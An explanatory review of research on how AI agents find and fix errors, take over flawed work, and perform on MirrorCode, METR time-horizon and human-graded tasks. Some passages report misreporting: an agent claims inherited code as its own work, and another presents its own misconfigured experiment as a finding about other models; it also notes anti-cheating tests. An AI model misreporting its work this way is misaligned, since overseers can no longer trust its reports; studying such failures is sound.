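Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning and marked the first logical error in each, if there was one. In one example, a model sorting four words alphabetically drops "hypochlorite" from its list at the fourth step. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where such errors were. The best model, GPT-4, gave the right location, or correctly reported no error, only 52.87% of the time. When the researchers supplied the location and had a model continue from that point, it corrected many wrong answers and made few right ones wrong.

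When asked to check every step separately, the model found more errors but also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, probably because each extra check was another chance for a false alarm.

Language models still struggle to locate errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that this is true even when models are given a correct solution. Coding agents tend to open the right file but miss the relevant lines, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*.

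Part of the problem may be that models examine their own text less critically than other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that level, a model that corrected 80% of a user's errors would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but did not use it. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic, finding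 that ordinary models often corrected errors planted in their reasoning. Both findings can be true, since a model that corrects only 28% of its errors still corrects many of them.

But planted errors are probably easier to catch than a model's natural ones. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as if they came from someone else. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Presenting a mistake as someone else's helps with some natural mistakes, but models may lack the knowledge to catch many of the others.

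### What training has changed

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical example in ordinary chat datasets contains no phrases that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while the typical example in two datasets written by reasoning models contains 30 to 170. Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer. Developers usually train them to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers.

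Reasoning models often re-examine their work but seldom change their answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models. More than 90% of the re-examinations confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8–47.8% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 percentage points. These figures probably understate self-correction, because they exclude errors that a model fixes before it reaches a first answer.

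Training on solutions with more re-examination does help, but apparently mostly by improving the model's first answers, not its corrections. Kang and colleagues cut solutions off after the first or the sixth candidate answer and trained separate models on equal amounts of each. Models trained on the longer solutions scored 4.05 points higher. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and corrections for 0.3.

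Directly training a model to correct itself is hard. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) summarizes two problems that Kumar and colleagues identified in 2024 with training on example corrections. The model may learn to fix the errors in the examples but still miss its own, or it may learn to give a good first answer and hardly revise it. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) describes a different problem with reinforcement learning. A model can only learn from corrections it makes during training, and it rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one. In a small pilot, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained two models on verified corrections. They got better at predicting the text of a correction, but when they had to continue from an error, they solved fewer problems than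 models with the standard training.

Some developers build mistakes into the training data for agents. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) takes a record of expert work and inserts a wrong tool call, its result, and a note that the call failed. The expert's original action comes next, and it is the right action with or without the mistake. This should teach an agent to carry on after an obvious failure, but it gives the agent no practice in finding a hidden one.

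Newer models benefit from reviewing their own answers on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models answered questions and then revised their answers without outside feedback. The biggest gains were on SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A model can check its own answer by substituting the values into the formula. The last two columns of the table are shares of all questions.

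| Model and task | Right before review | Right after review | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple-choice reasoning questions | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

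On the last two tasks, the models changed many answers, but the changes did almost as much harm as good. Within BBEH, review also tended to help more on the kinds of question whose answers were easier to verify. Stav and colleagues did not test whether using the extra model calls for fresh attempts would have helped more, so Huang and colleagues' point about fair comparisons still applies.

### Mistakes that stay in the environment

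An agent's mistake may leave behind a broken file or a changed setting, which is harder to undo than a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Many such mistakes produce an error message immediately, and agents usually deal with those, although they sometimes repeat an action despite the message. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* covers 1,805 runs by eight models. Successful runs averaged 2.09 errors and recovered from 95.0% of them, while failed runs averaged 2.71 errors. The company concludes that recovery is what separates success from failure, but this is partly true by definition, since a run that never recovers from a serious error can't succeed.

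Agents seldom try to undo a mistake unless someone asks them to. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) let agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard drift off course, then tested whether they could get back to an earlier state. Screenshots can look the same when hidden settings differ, so the researchers also replayed the remaining steps of a successful run and checked whether the task still came out right. Without instructions to go back, the agents rarely tried, and EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the study, succeeded less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions to restore the earlier state raised success by about 18 percentage points on average, so the agents had some ability to recover that they did not use unprompted.

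### Taking over work that looks finished

Errors are harder to find when nothing signals a failure. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent takes over work that another agent has wrongly submitted as complete. This is common, for instance when a user opens a new session on code from an earlier one.

Three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-3.8-27B and GLM-5.3) first attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench and from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The researchers kept attempts that the model had declared complete but that failed the hidden tests. Two people reviewed each attempt and discarded those that were not coherent attempts at the task or whose tests did not match the request. This left 198 starting states from 111 tasks. The median DeepSWE state passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

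Five other models then received the original request and the inherited files, but no record of the earlier attempt and no sign that it had failed. On DeepSWE, the inherited changes appeared as uncommitted edits, so an agent could see and discard them. For comparison, each model also attempted the same tasks from a clean start with the same budget.

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean start | DeepSWE, inherited work | Terminal-Bench, clean start | Terminal-Bench, inherited work |
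|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Every agent did worse with inherited work than from a clean start, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and 20.6 to 34.9 on Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench figures rest on only 21 tasks. On DeepSWE, Gemini and GLM scored best from a clean start but fell behind GPT-6-Sol and Qwen with inherited work.

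In 58.9–88.2% of the failed DeepSWE runs, depending on the agent, the same tests were failing at the end as at the start. Li and colleagues attribute this to "acceptance bias", arguing that an agent lets the inherited work define what remains to be done and does not check it against the request. In failed runs, the agents kept 86.4–98.6% of the lines they inherited, and no agent discarded the work and started over. In one case, Gemini inspected the inherited changes, ran the package's own tests, which all passed, and submitted without changing a file. In its closing message, it claimed the work as its own: "I have implemented the requested encryption package." Eleven hidden tests still failed, all of which Gemini had passed from a clean start.

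### Acceptance, or failure to see the fault?

Acceptance bias is only one possible explanation for the drop. The difficulty of the remaining tests can't account for much of it, because agents starting from scratch passed 72.8–88.4% of the tests that the inherited work failed, while agents continuing from that work passed only 14.4–47.7% of them.

The agents inspected the inherited changes in every run. Li and colleagues also tracked files that the reference solution changes but the earlier agent had left alone. Agents with inherited work opened at least one such file in 37.6–64.0% of runs but edited one in only 6.7–15.0%. Agents that started from scratch edited one in 40.5–47.9% of runs.

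The agents may instead have looked for faults and failed to find them, which is harder to rule out. An agent that starts from scratch works from the request and can get a detail right without noticing that it was missing. An agent that inherits nearly correct code has to find a small fault in it, which is the ability that Tyen and colleagues found weakest. The same tests would fail whether the agents could not find the faults or simply accepted the code. One way to separate these explanations, which Li and colleagues did not try, would be to tell some agents that the code fails. If those agents then fixed it, acceptance was the problem.

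Their closer reading of failed runs suggests that the cause differs between agents. GPT-6-Sol identified a defect and tried but failed to repair it in 11 of 30 sampled failures. Gemini, Qwen and GLM each did so in at most two of 30. For those three, runs that kept more of the inherited code succeeded less often, by 14.0 to 22.7 points. This fits acceptance bias, but it would also happen if agents rewrote code only when they had found a fault.

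An earlier experiment gives some support to the second explanation. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduced FixedBench, a set of 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified where the code already contains the correct fix, so the agent should leave it alone, apart from tests and comments. Five models in four harnesses made needless changes in 35–65% of cases, a tendency the researchers call "action bias".

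Here the agents change correct code, which looks like the opposite of the acceptance bias in SWE-Residual, where they leave faulty code in place. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested two models on 150 bugs where the existing fix was faulty. The table shows how often each model left the code unchanged.

| Model and instruction | Correct fix left alone | Faulty fix left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
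| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to reproduce the bug first and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, told to reproduce the bug first and change nothing if it is gone | 88.5% | 93.6% |

An agent that could tell good fixes from bad ones would usually leave correct fixes alone (first column) and rarely leave faulty ones alone (second column). These agents left faulty fixes alone at least as often as correct ones. The longer instruction made them edit less in both cases, so it made them less willing to act but no better at judging when to. If the agents had merely accepted the faulty fixes without testing them, telling them to test should have led to more repairs, but it led to fewer. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the same instruction also allowed them to stop.

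An agent may edit code even after recognizing that the bug is already fixed. When Gloaguen and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug but did not mention the option of changing nothing, it recognized the fix in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%. When the prompt also mentioned that option, it recognized the fix in 81.0% of runs and left the code alone in 80.5%. More thinking time made no significant difference to GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers suspect that training is responsible for the unnecessary edits, because most training tasks reward a change to the code.

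### Does it help to know about the earlier attempt?

More information about a failed attempt can make the next one worse. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which agents took over Terminal-Bench tasks that the weak model GPT-4o mini had failed. The agents averaged 11.2% success, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark. Some of this drop may be because tasks that a weak model fails are likely to be harder than average.

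Agents did best when Letta gave them only the altered machine, worse when it added a summary of the earlier actions, and worst when it added the full list. The company calls this "context pollution", meaning that the record of a failure distracts or misleads the agent that reads it. The models in this test are now old, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

Reflexion agents, by contrast, did better with notes on a failure. They began a new attempt at the task with a signal that the last one had failed and a short lesson from it. Letta's agents inherited the damaged machine and read an account of actions with no diagnosis of what had gone wrong.

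The SWE-Residual results favor restarting from a clean copy when someone knows that the work is faulty but not where. Gemini succeeded on 72.2% of the DeepSWE tasks when it restarted and on 20.0% when it continued from the faulty work. The case for a full restart is weaker if software can return the agent to a point before the error. Bang and colleagues tested this on tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed. With only a few retries, resuming from an intermediate step worked better than starting over.

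## How well do agents do on tasks with a clear specification?

In SWE-Residual, agents that took over nearly finished code had only a written request to check it against, and they usually left the code's faults unfixed. Agents should do better when they can run a program to settle any question about the required behavior. MirrorCode, a benchmark released in June 2026, lets them do this on tasks that could take a person weeks. The research group Epoch AI built it with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

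### Rebuilding a program without its source code

In each task in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent must rewrite an existing command-line program from scratch. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters, and software for compression and cryptography. The agent gets the program's documentation, some example test inputs, and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It succeeds only if its version produces exactly the same output as the original on every test, and each target has hundreds or thousands of tests.

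Having the original program removes a common source of ambiguity. If the agent in the date-parser example had been copying an existing parser, it could have entered "03/04/2026" and seen which date the parser returned. Most software work has no finished version to consult, so MirrorCode's tasks are more clearly specified than the ones programmers usually give to agents.

Epoch AI's harness is a simple ReAct agent from Inspect, an open-source library for testing AI systems. The model can run shell commands, edit files, and call a tool that scores its code against the visible tests without ending the attempt. When the record of the attempt outgrows the context window, the harness compacts it. The agent ends the attempt by submitting its work.

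An agent that could see every test could pass by storing the expected outputs in a table, so Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests. An agent could also write code that runs the original program and copies its output. To prevent this, the harness runs the agent's code in a separate sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that does not contain the original, then compares the outputs as text. The agent has no internet access, so it cannot download the original's source code.

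Epoch AI also told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded with the current harness. This is better evidence that the harness resists cheating than a lack of cheating in ordinary runs, although a more capable model might find a method these agents missed.

MirrorCode's budgets are unusually large. An attempt on many coding benchmarks costs $1–10, even when the task would take a person weeks. An attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode programs cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days without human intervention. The original experiments had no time limit, but Epoch AI's leaderboard now stops each attempt after seven days or 10 billion tokens.

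### What the agents rebuilt, and where they failed

The best-known success is Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2–17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80–680 hours, which would make the agent about 6 to 49 times as fast.

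Under the benchmark's rule, gotree doesn't count as solved, because even the best versions failed one of its 2,001 tests, an unusual case in a command for changing date annotations. Epoch AI calls these versions near-perfect, which seems fair, since most users would never run into the fault.

Requiring every test to pass makes large programs much harder than small ones, even if the agent is equally good at each part. Suppose an agent gets each command right with probability 0.98, and errors are independent. It would get every command right in a 40-command program about 45% of the time. For a program with 200 commands, that falls to less than 2%.

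Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at the launch in June, 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, but none rebuilt a large one. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

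Newer models have since replaced all three, and the launch scores are not comparable with those on Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard. The leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs. Agents get three attempts to rebuild each program in each of two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. The score is the average success rate over all attempts, so an agent that succeeds once in three attempts gets a third of the credit, whereas pass@3 would give it full credit.

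According to the researchers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. The agents also had particular trouble with giac_subset, a mathematics package, and mailauth, a library that authenticates email.

The Decoder reports that failed attempts on MirrorCode typically passed 90% or more of the tests. This figure alone doesn't show whether an agent ran out of budget or submitted work it believed was complete. An agent that still fails a visible test can see that it hasn't finished. It can't see the hidden tests, but it can look for the same faults by inventing new inputs and comparing its program's output with the original program's, so failing a hidden test is partly a result of not testing widely enough.

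Models may also have an unfair advantage, because the targets are open-source programs whose code was probably in their training data. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them. A program written after the models' training ended would be a cleaner test.

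Another objection, from a reader who commented on Epoch AI's announcement, is that most of the targets are collections of standard functions with little overall design, so an agent can divide the work into small, familiar pieces. Epoch AI maintains that a full rebuild requires the agent to devise a structure for the whole program, because it has no source code to translate piece by piece. The objection probably applies more to a toolkit like gotree, which has many commands, than to an interpreter, where one mistake can affect every program it runs.

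### Measuring tasks by human working time

MirrorCode's estimates of human working time are rough. METR has built a more systematic measure, the time horizon, from tasks that people have mostly attempted under timed conditions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks where the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Despite its name, the time horizon is not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

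To estimate a time horizon, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

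The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be, so someone who already knows the code could often finish sooner. METR also requires a task to be a coherent piece of work. It does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could do them at once. By this standard, if different engineers could build a MirrorCode program's commands separately, the program is a shorter task than its total working time suggests.

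Horizons have grown quickly. The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra, a METR researcher.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
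| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

METR updated its estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months.

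These horizons apply to self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole, so a one-week horizon does not mean an agent can replace an employee for a week.

### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks long enough that the agent fails some of them. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took humans eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those, so the times for the other 26 were estimates.

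When an agent solves most of the available tasks, small changes in its results can change the horizon a lot. Suppose β is 0.8 and an agent solves 60% of the tasks that take a person 16 hours. The formula gives a horizon of about 27 hours. If the agent solves 70% of them, the horizon is about 46 hours. With only ten such tasks, one extra success would cause that increase.

The choice of statistical method also matters more for recent models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes correcting a mistake in how the curve was fitted, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older models.

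Estimates of how long tasks take people add further uncertainty. METR treated each task's average human time as exact and left out failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, relaxed these assumptions. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than it appears from the successful attempts alone. If the human times were systematically too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of growth is more certain than the horizon of any one model.

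Even an accurate time horizon can be misread, because the same proportional increase in human time adds more difficulty for an AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

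Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to make. In a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post criticizing the time horizon, someone from METR said MirrorCode had been one attempt to make them, but its programs were less representative of the tasks already in METR's suite. Models could also apparently solve part of it before it was finished. The November update includes longer tasks, according to Faisal, but its full title still describes model capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

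### Is the chance of failure constant?

A 50% success rate is too low for most practical uses, so it matters how much shorter a task has to be before an agent becomes reliable. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal error during each minute's worth of human work. Its probability of completing a task of length t is then

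S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is again the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An agent completes half of the tasks of length h, a quarter of those of length 2h, and an eighth of those of length 3h.

To find the 80% horizon, set S(t) to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

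METR measured a steeper loss than Ord predicted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced time horizons, found that the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original figures for two later models, which can be compared directly with Ord's prediction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured by METR | Measured ratio |
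|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

METR later raised both 50% horizons when it changed its tasks, so these numbers are lower than those in the earlier table. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, according to METR, so the ratio between them has probably not changed much. If the ratio is 0.18, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven hours.

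METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the measured ratio depends partly on the fit. On that curve, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), so a ratio of 0.18 corresponds to a β of about 0.8. But METR's results for individual tasks also conflict with a single constant failure rate.

For tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, Ord's formula gives GPT-5 success rates of 40–63%, based on a 137-minute half-life. At those rates, an agent that tried each task six times would succeed every time on at most about 6% of them. But in METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

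Human working time therefore captures only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. Ord's model can still hold if the failure rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 118 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18, the same as GPT-5's, even though success rates within each half follow Ord's formula exactly.

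More retries would probably help little on the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed on every attempt.

### An attack on a signature scheme

Time horizons are based on how long tasks take humans, so they can't be applied to problems that nobody has solved. AI models have still solved some of these problems where the goal was precise. The two examples below don't show how often models succeed, because companies tend to announce breakthroughs and not failed attempts that took as much effort.

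*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, which was a candidate for a US digital-signature standard. Digital signatures prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. HAWK's designers intended it to resist attack even by quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years without breaking it. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers usually measure in bits. Breaking a 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and halving its strength reduces this to about 2⁶⁴. No one had yet deployed HAWK, so the attack did not endanger real signatures.

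The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. That is roughly $1,700 an hour, compared with $18 an hour for rebuilding gotree, so the work probably involved many parallel calls to the model.

Part of an attack like this is easy to check. Anyone can test a recovered secret key by signing a message with it and verifying the signature with the public key. But even a weakened full-size key may take too much computation to break in practice, so researchers may only be able to run the attack on smaller keys. They then need a mathematical argument to estimate how much work full-size keys would take, and other experts have to judge that argument. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026). They knew the scheme best and had the most reason to defend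 it, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack is sound.

People contributed more here than in a MirrorCode run, where the agent works alone. A researcher worked with the model throughout, and the designers had already specified the scheme and its claimed security precisely enough to give an attack a definite target.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

In 3-SAT, a version of the SAT problem, the formula is a list of three-part conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and a choice of true-or-false values must satisfy them all. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible choices. Methods faster than trying them all have existed for decades, but their running time still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this was unavoidable. In its usual form, it stated that for some constant δ > 0, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on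 the hardest problems.

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) refutes the hypothesis. The notation o(n) means that the exponent, as a fraction of n, shrinks toward zero as n grows. One example is n/log₂ n, which is a tenth of n when there are 1,024 variables and a twentieth when there are about a million. Such an algorithm can still be too slow to use, and the result does not settle the more famous P versus NP question of whether problems like 3-SAT have algorithms whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n.

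This result needs a proof because it covers every formula of every size, and running the algorithm on even a million formulas would show only how it performs on those. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes OpenAI's own refutation, which the company published on 26 October with a proof that the proof checker Lean had verified. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, including how it counts the algorithm's steps.

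Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI published its solution ten days later, so the model could not have copied it. People had supplied the question, which theorists had stated precisely around the turn of the century. People also improved on the answer, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement.

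## What happens when the check does not capture the task?

A rebuilt MirrorCode program or a formal proof is, for practical purposes, finished once it passes its check. Most work isn't like this. The tests may cover only part of what a person wants, there may be no automatic test, or the agent may find a way to pass without doing the work. In these cases, a harness can't rely on retrying until something passes.

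### Code that passes the tests but is not good enough to use

In the date-parser example, all three tests passed at step 6. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into a project, could still reject the change because of problems the tests don't detect. The project might already have a date parser that the agent should have reused, or the new code might be hard to read.

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would object to code changes written by models. Four maintainers of three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They accepted each change or asked for further work, and gave their main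 reason.

Maintainers are not always consistent, so the study also included 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores after this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

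The adjustment could be off in either direction. It assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they accept some bad ones, the adjusted merge rate is too high and the true gap is larger. But maintainers may also have recognized some of the human fixes and judged them more leniently, in which case 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller.

Some rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and these problems were more common in GPT-5's work than in that of Anthropic's models. Other rejected changes broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported bug. Better tests could have caught these failures in how the code behaved, but it is harder to write a test for readability.

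Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Unlike a passing test, a comment such as "use the existing parser" gives an agent something specific to fix. The study also found that merge rates had improved more slowly than automated scores, with a difference of 9.6 points a year. This difference in improvement is much less certain than the gap between the two measures. The difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis covered only models that had been the best available at their release.

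An earlier and smaller experiment, METR's *Research Update*, estimated how much work remains after the tests pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. Staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and found none ready to merge. For the four that had passed, they estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to finish each, mostly because the agent had written too few tests and left the documentation incomplete. The original maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do a whole task, so the agent's work was still useful.

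More attempts would not have closed this gap. The formula for faulty checks implies that a harness that submits any change that passes the tests will also submit those that maintainers reject.

### Work that only people can grade

Many office tasks have no tests to pass. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to colleagues. The 11 tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

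The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in the house style and given many examples to follow, it produced a chart cluttered with information.

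An agent can also go wrong without getting an error message. While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Because the experiment had run and produced numbers, nothing forced the agent to check its setup. A person who knew what such results usually look like would probably have been suspicious.

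Newer versions of both models also fell short of the standard for employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in a later test met it, although two of them hold the top places on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment to METR's latest evaluation. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason may be how developers train them. Reinforcement learning works well on coding and mathematics because a program can score the answers, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

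### Research with a score and research without one

Parts of research can be scored, even though research might seem to be the clearest example of work without a check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods that would make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and revealing private information. Existing benchmarks measured all ten.

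Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one behavior at a time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it to a forum that the other four could read. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours. Each proposal began in a fresh session so that the context did not keep growing, and a file recorded what the agent had already tried.

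The score was designed to be hard to raise by luck or by narrow tricks. On each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had achieved half of the possible improvement. The program then took the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would get 40% from an ordinary average but zero from the geometric mean. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

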